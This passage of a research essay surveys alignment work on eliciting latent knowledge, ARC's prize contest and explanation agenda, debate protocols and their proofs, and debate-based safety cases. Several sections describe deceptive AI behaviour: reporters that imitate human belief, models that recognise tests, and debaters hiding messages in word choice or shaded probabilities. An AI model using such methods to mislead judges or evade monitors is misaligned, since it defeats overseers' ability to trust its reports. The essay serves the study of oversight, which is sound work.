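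Five months later, he and Barnes reported obfuscated arguments as a problem they could not fix. In a later comment under *Learning the prior*, he wrote that finding a suitable *Z* seemed really hard and was perhaps the original problem in another form. To compete with a neural network, *Z* would have to look quite a lot like the network's weights. The ELK report then added a counterexample to imitative generalisation. So one of the people who knew these schemes best saw no candidate obstruction in July 2020, and within a year and a half he had co-written accounts of two. On this record, an expert's failure to think of a serious objection seems to be weak evidence that there isn't one.

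The underlying idea is older than any of the schemes. Christiano and colleagues credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who used the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding the correspondence between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. They also cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, for an earlier discussion of what they regard as essentially the same counterexample. A reviewer of *ARC's first technical report*, the forum post that announced the ELK report, thought that readers underappreciated how old the problem was and praised the report mainly for its presentation.

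Recognition of the problem came 25 months after the debate paper of May 2018 if we date it to *Inaccessible Information*, and 43 months after if we date it to the ELK report. The earlier date is better, because Christiano already doubted the schemes for this reason in June 2020. With that date, *Learning the prior* counts as a fix that failed. If we go by first mention instead, the problem wasn't found late, since researchers at MIRI had discussed it before debate was proposed. Apparently nobody who proposed the schemes in 2018 connected that discussion to them in print.

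### Builder and breaker

ARC looks for such problems by playing a game with two roles. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad one that it might produce instead. If the builder can show that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would avoid the bad reporter, the breaker has to find another story. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

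A counterexample has to describe a case in which the model understands the question and has the knowledge to answer it correctly, but gives a plainly wrong answer. ARC accepts unlikely cases because it fears that methods which work on human-level systems may stop working soon afterwards, with little time to replace them. Researchers can also test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment.

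A reader commenting on *ARC's first technical report* proposed matching states in the predictor's model with states in the person's model by comparing the observations each model predicts after any series of actions. Christiano replied with the counterexample of a vault in which someone has connected the camera and the controls to a box that simulates what a person would expect. All the observations would match, so by this measure the tampered-with vault would be identical to a safe one.

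The reader answered that the system would have no incentive to seek out such a state, and that real-world events might expose the fake. Christiano worried that actually protecting the diamond gets harder as the task becomes more demanding, while the fake stays about as difficult, so a search may eventually select the fake. He had first seen this counterexample in an older paper, so even within the game some of the breaker's moves were not new.

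### Better answers to train on

The ELK report works through nine strategies. The simplest, training on easy questions, fails because of the human simulator. The next three are meant to produce labels for cases that an ordinary observer would get wrong.

One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer happens to check 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. The breaker responds with a reporter that still reasons in human terms but checks all hundred weaknesses. It does as well as the direct translator on every training example, but fails later, when the system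 exploits an effect in transistors that depends on physics no person understands.

The obvious response is to improve people's understanding by having AI assistants, trained by debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling, do the necessary science and explain the results. The breaker grants that this works but objects that it could take too much compute. The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. The assistants learn through something more like research, and there is no general reason to expect that to be as efficient. For example, a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more compute to train than one that only predicts the fold. With a realistic amount of compute, even well-assisted people may never learn some of what the predictor knows. A reporter that simulates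 those people will pass all their checks and still miss some tampering.

This counterexample makes ELK a problem for debate and amplification, even if both work as described. The counterexample depends on ARC's requirement that a solution cost only slightly more than training an unsafe system, so a developer with no limit on cost could avoid it. ARC sets this requirement because developers compete, and someone may deploy the cheaper system despite the risk.

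Imitative generalisation is meant to close this gap by searching directly for the changes to a person's picture of the world that give the best predictions. But the best picture may not include diamonds or robbers, a counterexample called ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues compare it to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. People could run the code and predict everything, but would still have to find out which parts of it correspond to the diamond. They might do this much faster than they could have discovered the physics, because the right correspondence may be obvious once somebody finds it. But Christiano and colleagues could not explain how people would recognise it in general, so the original problem remains.

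### Penalties for the wrong kind of reporter

The other five strategies accept that both reporters fit the data and add a penalty that should fall more heavily on the human simulator.

A penalty on complexity may stop favoring the direct translator as the predictor becomes more complex. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but that model has a fixed size, while the translator may grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents a room as solid objects, counting the people in it is fairly simple. If it uses molecules instead, the translation gets longer, and it gets longer again with atoms or fields. Eventually simulating a person takes less description than translating. The report says that this example isn't very realistic and that the translation can't keep getting longer forever, because the physical world is only so complex.

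Developers could also penalize a reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it uses. This would favor the direct translator if the predictor calculates events roughly in the order they happen. The predictor would then work out that a robber took the diamond before it finishes predicting the video. The direct translator could answer from that earlier computation, whereas the human simulator would also need the later computation that determines whether the video will contain a clue.

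The breaker responds with a robber who first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and steals the diamond only if the tampering has worked. Just after the tampering, it is possible to predict what people will believe, but not yet whether the diamond will be stolen. If a reporter stops as soon as it can predict either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, it will use less computation than a truthful reporter and wrongly report that the diamond is safe.

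Penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors also fails. The human simulator would normally incur the penalty, because it needs only the video, but it can avoid this by memorising its own predictor and producing nonsense for any other. There is little to memorise if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws might.

Christiano and his co-authors were less certain about the other two penalties, on computation time and on inconsistent answers to related questions. A human simulator might have to solve very hard problems to keep its stories consistent, while the direct translator could reuse work the predictor has already done. The breaker can reply that the problems in the training data might not be hard enough, or that producing consistent false stories might be easy. They called their consistency argument far from watertight, and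 by the end of the report they were no longer sure that ELK had any fundamental difficulty, rather than a series of technical difficulties with particular approaches.

### What a worst-case counterexample establishes

These arguments show that a given strategy doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid learning the human simulator, but not that a real system would learn it. The contest rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledge that the situations described there "may or may not come up in practice".

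The report itself gives reasons to think some of the counterexamples are unlikely. It does not predict a deep mismatch in physics, with people thinking about objects and the AI system about atoms. It presents messy differences that have no short description as a greater concern, and points out that researchers could recognise some of the computations inside large language models but not many others. That is a reason to take the concern seriously, but it falls well short of evidence that reporters go wrong.

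Christiano and his co-authors also described what they would do if somebody gave them a powerful system tomorrow. They would train many reporters, with different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. They thought this could plausibly work for ontology mismatch in practice, but they were pessimistic about large models that have learned to run their own optimisation processes.

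The evidence for obfuscated arguments is somewhat better, because Barnes encountered one in an actual debate. The ELK report contains no comparable observation. To find out how often the failure it describes happens, researchers would have to train reporters on easy cases and test them on hard ones where someone knows the truth.

A counterexample on paper is still enough to make this a conceptual problem, though it is less clear how much it should lower anyone's confidence. It rules out a proof that debate is safe at any scale, but it matters very little to someone who expects models to generalise well from easy questions.

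The report is unusually open about what might be missing. It very tentatively divides ELK into ontology identification and learned optimisation, and says it is unclear whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### The prize contest

In early 2022 ARC invited the public to play the builder. It had already given four existing proposals retroactive prizes of between $1,000 and $5,000, and had added the counterexamples to those proposals to its list. To qualify for a new prize, a strategy had to survive every counterexample already published, so that the breaker would need to assume something new about the world to defeat it. ARC summarised these counterexamples as nine features that a difficult case could have. Prizes started at $5,000, and ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either seemed sufficiently promising or took a new idea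 to break.

In the first round, Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* counted 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and gave $70,000 to eight of them. The final totals, in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, were:

- 197 proposals;
- 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000;
- 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each;
- $274,000 in all.

The contest awarded about one prize for every six proposals. This ratio isn't quite a success rate, because people could submit several proposals but could not win a separate prize for each. No proposal won $50,000 and, judging by the announced awards, none withstood the counterexamples.

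ARC said that it had already considered most of the submitted approaches and had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. On its results page, it sorted about 90% of the submissions into families. By my reading of the headings, there are 16: seven that earned prizes, two that earned honourable mentions and seven others. ARC credited 29 entries to six of the prize-winning families.

| Prize-winning family | Entries credited | How the breaker defeats it |
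|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that are useful to another AI system | 16 | The reporter hides a code in details that people can't check |
| Penalise using too many parts of the predictor | 6 | Working out what people will believe may take fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Train a series of reporters for ever stronger predictors | 3 | A new way of predicting appears, and simulating people is the cheaper way to cover it |
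| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 | The best compression may itself simulate a person |
| Require answers to change smoothly as the world changes | 1 | The predictor's internal state may not change smoothly with the world |
| Use the reporter to make "what if" changes inside the predictor | 1 | The reporter detects the change and describes what a person would expect to follow |
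| Have the predictor use a model of human reasoning as a tool | None listed | The predictor gets more use from the tool by giving it invented problems |

The largest family of proposals relied on the idea that a truthful report should be useful to another AI system, such as one that tries to guess the predictor's internal state. The breaker's simplest reply is that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Proposals that failed against this counterexample got at most an honourable mention. Better ones limited the wording and made the answers consistent with each other. The breaker then needed a new counterexample, which assumed that the reporter picks a false but believable story about the world and hides the information in its choice of story. ARC called this assumption a substantive further one and gave these proposals prizes.

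The contest kept producing new counterexamples, at least one for each family that won prizes. But nearly all were variations on a single failure, in which a reporter tracks what people would believe and finds an easy way to satisfy one more test. ARC admitted that some were close to ones it had already published. For example, the argument against adaptively choosing which parts of the predictor to use has the same structure as the careful robber. Counting seven new problems would therefore be misleading, and it is more accurate to count one problem with several new variants. Any estimate of what remains unseen will depend heavily on which count is used.

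The convergence is also weaker evidence that few ideas were left than it would be if the 197 people had worked independently. They had all read the same report, with its Bayes nets and its two reporters, and had advice from ARC about which directions were promising. They were also looking for solutions to a known problem, and had little reason to look for other problems.

### From honest reporters to explanations

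ARC then tried to explain why the predictor expects to see a diamond, instead of looking for a penalty that favours the direct translator. In its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ARC described an open problem about such explanations as central to its work on ELK.

The explanations it describes are heuristic arguments, like those mathematicians use to guess what is true before they can prove it. For instance, a number near *n* is prime with probability about 1/ln *n*. If *n* being prime were independent of *n* + 2 being prime, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln *n*)². Adding this up over all *n* gives an infinite total, so one should expect infinitely many such pairs. This isn't a proof, and the independence assumption is only a default that a better argument can correct.

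If developers had an explanation of why the diamond appears in the training videos, they could check whether it also explains why the diamond would appear under a new plan. Normally, the camera shows a diamond because there is one in the room. If it would show one because of a screen in front of the lens, the plan is suspicious even though the video looks the same. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers wouldn't need a truthful reporter, and nobody would have to understand the explanation.

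David Matolcsi, who worked on this agenda at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, published a series of posts in 2025 about why he had become sceptical. He worried most about empirical regularities. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of a fact about the training data that nothing inside the model explains, so an explanation of the model's behaviour has to be able to take that fact as given. But if it can also take as given that "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", it is useless, because deception could be the reason for the good behaviour. ARC needed a way to tell which regularities an explanation could take as given.

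The other obstacle, capacity allocation, arises because the search for explanations has limited computing power. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. A search that rewards good explanations might use all its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't use, and never explain the part where the model plans to deceive someone. Matolcsi thought ARC would have to reward explanations only for covering what the model knows, and wasn't sure this even made sense.

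A commenter replied that ordinary training already makes such choices. Nobody tells a network which facts to memorise and which to derive from a general rule, and a good measure of explanations might sort them in the same way. The response was that training only has to produce accurate predictions, while a search for explanations has to uncover scheming even when that doesn't improve accuracy, and ignore countless other things that don't matter for accuracy either. That objection to the analogy seems fair, at least as the analogy stood in 2025.

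### What became of the two obstacles

Christiano replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer answers. ARC had once been willing to treat some logical facts, such as the rule that a queen is worth nine pawns, as regularities that needed no explanation. This was dangerous because "the model tells the truth" could then also be accepted without explanation. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, it should be possible to work out from a chess program's internals how much less often it wins after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing many games. ARC allows unexplained regularities only in data from the outside world.

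Christiano also said that explanations no longer seem to need anything like capacity allocation. ARC's estimators now have the form *G*ₘ(*X* | π), where *X* is the quantity to estimate, *m* is the computing budget and π is a body of advice about the model's structure. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to build up a π of roughly the same size during training and use it for typical questions about that network. Unimportant details stay out of π, and the estimator handles them by computing for longer, so nobody has to decide in advance which behaviours to explain.

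These changes answer the objections as Matolcsi put them, but they do so by giving ARC a harder goal. ARC now has to capture all the structure in a model, where before it could hope to explain selected behaviours. Christiano acknowledged that this makes the agenda look a lot more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. The question of what to explain also remains for facts about the outside world, since ARC still has to decide which of them to model. Christiano's answer is to prefer simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to state, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts wouldn't select it. This criterion is reasonable, but ARC hasn't tested it, and Christiano expects that to be possible only once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

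Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the new target, the matching sampling principle, in more detail. This is the conjecture that for any network architecture and any degree of precision, there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture. Sampling means running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. "Mechanistic" has no exact definition, but the rule of thumb is that the estimator never assumes unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

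The post illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 530 scores of +1 and 470 of −1, a total of 60. Sampling treats the other numbers as similar, so it divides 60 by 1,000 and gives 0.06. A mechanistic estimator treats the scores as evenly split and unrelated by default, so the 1,000 results don't change its estimate of zero for the rest. It divides 60 by 2³⁰ and gives about 0.00000006. If the scores behave like coin flips, the true average will typically be around 0.00003 above or below zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer.

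Estimating a model's risk of misbehaviour from its internals is meant to help catch deception. A model that misbehaves once in a billion runs will look safe in any ordinary sample, and one that recognises tests may look safe in all of them. The estimate might reveal the danger even if nobody ever saw the model misbehave, and developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

So far the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a method that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights and random inputs. But the case that matters is a trained network, whose weights are far from random. ARC has no non-trivial example that it fully understands of finding structure and turning it into advice, and the post says that continued failure to produce one would be a "huge red flag". The researchers have spent very little time on real data, though they now see that part as a set of well-defined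 technical questions.

Examining a model's weights only after training may also be too late. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. In the contest, ARC used this kind of scrambling to defeat proposals that tried to recognise a human simulator from its internals. ARC's own plan faces the same threat, so ARC would watch the whole of training and record structure as it forms.

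Matolcsi's obstacles have therefore mostly shifted from a philosophical question about which facts need explaining to a technical one about whether advice of a manageable size exists and whether anyone can find it. This is some progress, because the new question can have a clear negative answer, and Christiano presents the change as a way to succeed or fail faster. But the plan is now less connected to the vault problem, because mechanistic anomaly detection, which was supposed to tell a real diamond from a picture of one, has become optional and mostly deprioritized. According to the ARC post, its writer could not say how the method would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could spell it out. Five years after the ELK report, ARC still has no worst-case method for getting a truthful answer about the diamond.

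## What later proofs repaired and what they assume

By the end of 2020, debate needed rules that would let an honest debater win without more computing power than a liar. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, from November 2023, contains the first such rules with a proof. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater runs in polynomial time and the judge needs far less time than that.

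### Writing out the whole argument

The proof treats human judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers a question in a single step. Here it answers yes or no, as a person would. The debaters may consult it too, and their consultations represent a trained model's predictions of what a person would say. Only the judge's consultations involve a real person, so only those count as human work.

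Complexity theorists have long known how a weak checker can verify a huge computation with the help of a single untrusted prover. But their methods need a precise mathematical description of the computation. Nobody has one for human judgement, so it has to be treated as a black box, and the main theorems become false once the computation includes a black box. Debate gets around this by adding a second prover that competes with the first.

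The basic protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out her entire argument, including what she predicts a person would say wherever it needs human judgement.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, consulting a person at most once, and ignores the rest.

If the argument has *T* steps, the honest debater needs roughly *T* log *T* steps of work, and the number of human answers stays fixed however large *T* gets. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. Alice may also propose the solution, such as a plan with a justification, as long as people could in principle confirm it by checking everything.

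Obfuscation fails under these rules because Alice can't leave the flawed step unwritten, and Bob can afford to read every step.

People disagree, so the main theorem lets the oracle answer at random and has Alice predict probabilities. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of raters would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

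Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore needs a Lipschitz condition, which limits how strongly the final answer can depend on small shifts in human opinion. If two groups of raters never differ by more than one percentage point on any question, and the argument has a Lipschitz constant of *K*, the chance of a final "yes" differs by less than *K* points between the groups.

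*K* is never much larger than *T*, but the number of human answers grows with *K*², so debate only saves human effort if *K* is well below √*T*, which is 100 for an argument with 10,000 steps. The constants are also large. Even with *K* = 1, the judge in the published protocol collects about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. Presumably nobody tried to make this number small, and a version of the proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs, uses different constants. Still, a "constant" amount of human judgement in a theorem can be far more than anyone could pay for.

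### Arguments too long to write out

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the same work, explains which cases remained open. On a standard assumption about computation, people could judge anything an AI system computes if it were broken into small enough steps, and the number of steps would grow only polynomially. But polynomial growth can still be impractical, as with *n*¹⁰⁰. If a model has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, the version people can check might be about as long as the training data, even though the model answers almost immediately.

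Debaters would then want to follow the model's own short reasoning and expand only the part in dispute. Suppose this reasoning has 1,000 steps, each of which takes another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. Writing everything out takes a million steps, but if Bob picks one step for Alice to expand, she writes only 2,000. However, Bob may have no idea which of the 1,000 steps to pick, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

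The post explores a way for Bob to catch Alice making a false claim, by posing a similar problem whose answer he secretly knows. Suppose Alice claims to know that a huge number has no factors in any of a thousand ranges. Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice the same question about the product. If she makes the same claim, he can prove her wrong. For this to work, Bob must be able to generate solved problems that look just like the real one. This is easy for factoring, but the post also describes a puzzle, based on a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody could feasibly produce even one solved example. It leaves open which kinds of problem the method would work for.

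### Estimating where the flaw might be

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol that keeps the recursion but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover. Bob is the estimator, and his only job is to state probabilities. In the current version, a debate goes roughly like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob says how likely "yes" is. Alice gets a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
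2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Bob's new figures imply a probability for the claim that Alice split. If it differs from his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
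5. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim.
6. At the bottom level, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob was and whether she predicted the direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise at each level, so an honest Alice wins more when she catches Bob than she lost earlier.

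Suppose Alice is honest, the claim is true and Bob gives it only a 30% probability. Alice says this is too low and offers three true pieces of evidence, any two of which would establish the claim. If Bob admits that all three are almost certainly true, his figures imply that the claim is too, and Alice collects a gain for the 70-point difference. To stay consistent with 30%, he has to be wrong by at least 47 points about one of the pieces, and Alice then repeats the process with that piece. Eventually Bob gives a true answer that contradicts his earlier ones, or a person contradicts him.

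Now suppose that Alice is lying. She splits a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the claim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 times the round's stake nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 times the stake the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, as long as he is as uncertain about it as Alice.

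The general proof extends this to any strategy Alice might use. It starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely. Whenever Alice has some way to tell his estimates from the truth, the construction adjusts the estimates to remove the difference. Only a limited number of adjustments are possible, so the process ends with a Bob who is not too much more complex than Alice and whose errors she can't exploit. Nobody could run this procedure, because every adjustment requires knowing the truth. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training would find him. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou) describes the first end-to-end test of the protocol with language models.

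The resulting guarantee is about averages. If Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, her best strategy answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of the questions correctly, where *ε* is a chosen error level. With *ε* = 1%, that is over 95%. This holds only if, on nearly all questions, Alice has a stable argument whose subclaims she can answer herself. If these conditions fail, Alice's average payoff drops below a known threshold, which warns developers of the problem.

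### Arguments that hinge on one step

The stability assumption is that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability only slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's probability may be off by at most ρε.

Suppose people would settle a question by whether most of 99 published papers support the answer, and 66 really do. To deny the answer, Bob has to claim that at least 17 of those 66 don't support it. He can avoid naming the 17 by treating every group of 17 as equally likely, but the probability he gives each of the 66 papers is then off by 17/66, or about 26 percentage points. If only 50 papers support the answer, Bob has to deny just one, so two points of doubt about each are enough. If an argument needs all 99 of its steps to be true, even less doubt about each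 step is enough to deny it.

| Honest argument | Error on each subclaim that lets Bob deny the conclusion | Error left after three such levels | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree, and 50 are enough | 26% | 1.7% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and 50 are enough | 2% | 0.0008% | 50 |
| All 99 steps must be true | 1% | 0.0001% | 99 |

Errors this small leave an honest Alice with almost nothing to win, so she can't prove her case even if she knows the answer to every subclaim. But a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument either, because the proof that Bob can counter her doesn't use stability. So Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says the same in a footnote, explaining that the protocol gives no answer where stability fails, which is safe but not very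 useful if it happens often.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose making unstable arguments stable by voting over many independent pieces of evidence, but safety then depends on the evidence being independent. Three independent studies that are each 90% likely to be right have a correct majority about 97% of the time. If all three used the same data and so are right or wrong together, the figure is only 90%, and adding more such studies wouldn't help. The protocol has no way to check whether the evidence is independent.

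Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, but she commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the problem as one of usefulness, since judges could already stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She understood the stability condition to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the original post and found the paper's title a bit misleading.

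Irving agreed with her overall assessment. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, was less sure, because he thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that the problem was only about usefulness, and that the result should be significant news to them. Both points seem right. The proof gives a much better reason to trust the answers that debate gives, but no new way to accept an honest argument that is both long and fragile.

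Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the protocol needs something like the condition that Bob knows what Alice knows. He thought developers could meet this condition by using similar models for both roles and letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, she may steer the debate in ways Bob can't defend against. Unlike a failure of stability, this would make the protocol unsafe.

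### An error in the theorem, and a limit on what any protocol can do

The main theorem of the 2025 paper contained an error. A corrected version appeared in July 2026, thirteen months after the original. According to a footnote in that version, three researchers who were not original authors found and fixed the error and joined the paper as co-authors. The 2023 theorem on random human answers is less likely to contain this kind of error because it has a Lean proof.

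The corrected theorem takes a lot of work to apply. The bound on Bob's work contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice couldn't present 99 papers as 99 subclaims of one claim. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists reducing the work the estimator requires as an open problem and says all existing debate protocols are insufficient in at least some way.

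*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again splits her claim, but now states which subclaims are true. Bob first works out ρ, the sensitivity of her argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each matters, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a person can judge it.

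For the 66 papers, Bob picks one at random. He needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which subclaims are false. If most of the literature doesn't support Alice's answer, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, so he has at least a 26% chance of picking a false one. With three such levels, he catches her on average at least once every 59 debates or so. If her argument rested on 50 papers out of 99, catching her would take up to 125,000 debates, so the rules forbid such arguments.

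This protocol also has stronger guarantees. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. The 2025 guarantee holds only on average and requires Bob to have adapted to Alice's strategy.

The paper's most important result is probably a lower bound on how many answers Bob and the judge need from the human-judgement oracle. If an argument has *d* levels and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, they need on the order of ρ^*d* answers, whatever rules they follow. For the fragile literature review with three levels, being right 90% of the time would take at least 100,000 answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked in 2025 whether the stability condition was really necessary. Within this model it is, because no change to the protocol can avoid the need for so many answers.

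The remaining option is to change the model. The proof treats human judgement as a black box, and researchers might get further by making assumptions about how it works. Classical results on interactive proofs do this by using the code of the computation, but nobody expects to have such code for human judgement. Another hope is that Bob could somehow exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

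Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) arrived at a similar condition in *How to Avoid Debate*. They doubt that developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of whom tells the truth, so they use a single prover. This works if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, since the judge can then check a random sample. They also cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation, roughly because the judge must check every answer when a few wrong ones could change the result.

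These results agree, so stability is unlikely to be just a quirk of one protocol. The agreement also weakens the case for debate a little, because the judge may not need an opponent when an argument is robust in this sense. However, the method of Chen and colleagues needs a precise description of the whole computation at the start, whereas debaters can make up their subclaims as they go.

### How little the judge has to read

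Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked in *Debate is efficient with your time* how many bits a judge must read in total from the question and the debate. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, that number grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

The method resembles the 2023 protocol. After the debate, Alice writes out the calculation that a judge would make to reach a verdict, as a circuit of simple logical operations, and Bob points to one operation with the wrong result. The judge reads Bob's message to find the operation, then reads its result and two inputs to check it. For a circuit with a million operations, the judge reads about 20 bits to find the operation and three to check it.

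The paper's conclusion gives around 20 queries for a million-bit input, regardless of how complex the problem is. This is slightly optimistic, because 20 is the minimum if the answer depends on every bit, and the paper's upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the number of operations in the circuit is the cube of the input length, the bound is about 63. Both numbers are still tiny, and letting the judge choose at random what to read would hardly reduce them.

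A larger limitation is that the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, as the 2018 theorem does, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments. The paper lists limited debaters among its open problems, along with the effect of including questions about human values. For now, one proof shows that judges would need to read very little if the debaters were ideal, and another shows that limited debaters and their judge may need 100,000 answers for a fragile argument. The two are consistent because an ideal Bob would know exactly which part of the argument to point to.

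### Correct verdicts with a hidden message

The 2023 and 2025 proofs address whether debate rewards correct answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can give a correct answer and still pursue another aim through the way it argues, because it usually has many ways to win and may choose among them to serve that aim.

Holland and colleagues show that Alice could use the 2023 protocol to convey information that nobody asked for. The judge has to tolerate small errors in her probabilities, about 0.17 percentage points if *K* = 1. Alice could therefore shade all her estimates slightly upwards if some unrelated fact is true and slightly downwards if it is false. Each shift is too small to make her lose the debate, but the amount of information she conveys grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so a long transcript could reveal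 a lot. They propose comparing estimates across several rounds to look for a persistent bias. This gives the judge more work and limits only this strategy.

This is a mathematical demonstration, but no one has reported a model doing it. Whether it counts as a late-found problem depends on how serious it proves to be. The analysis appeared 34 months after the protocol, although in 2025 Pfau and Irving had raised a related worry about hidden choices.

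### Two ways to read the repairs

An optimist could see all this as ordinary scientific progress. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano had no fix for obfuscated arguments. Three years later a new protocol handled arguments that debaters can write out in full, and a year and a half after that another protocol kept the recursion. By late 2026 researchers had corrected its proof, simplified the rules and worked out exactly what they require. On this view, finding a problem late is no reason to expect failure, because people can work on a problem once they know about it.

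On another reading of this history, each proof deals with the problem by adding a condition that may not hold. The 2023 protocol needs an argument short enough to write out. The 2025 and 2026 protocols need a stable argument and a prover who can answer every subclaim. The 2025 protocol also needs a Bob who knows what Alice knows and whom training can produce. Anyone who counts obfuscated arguments as solved should add the failure of these conditions to the list of things that could go wrong.

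The record mostly supports this more pessimistic reading. Judges still can't accept long, fragile arguments from honest debaters without also accepting them from dishonest ones, and the lower bound means better rules alone won't change this as long as human judgement remains a black box. The error in the main theorem and the possibility of hidden messages also came as late surprises in research on the repairs.

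The stability assumption got attention early, unlike the 2018 assumption of unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and Irving presented it as a limitation from the start, and Barnes pressed them on it soon after the paper appeared. If it fails in practice, that will be disappointing, but researchers already know it could happen. They can also investigate it by taking questions that matter and looking for stable arguments that answer them. So far nobody knows how many important questions have one.

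## Problems found by writing out a full safety argument

The proofs of 2023 to 2026 are about who wins a debate, but a developer deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know whether a system that has learned to win debates honestly is safe to use. In May 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, all of AISI, wrote out the argument that would have to connect winning debates to safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they left the box for it blank in two places.

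Finding the blanks was a large part of the sketch's purpose. In its research agenda from the same month, UK AISI proposes breaking alignment plans into sketches like this one, "leaving unfilled holes for future research", and then finding people to fill them. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) argues that splitting a broad safety claim into parts has a practical benefit, because researchers can then work on the parts at the same time, using proofs for some and experiments for others.

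### What the debate safety case needs

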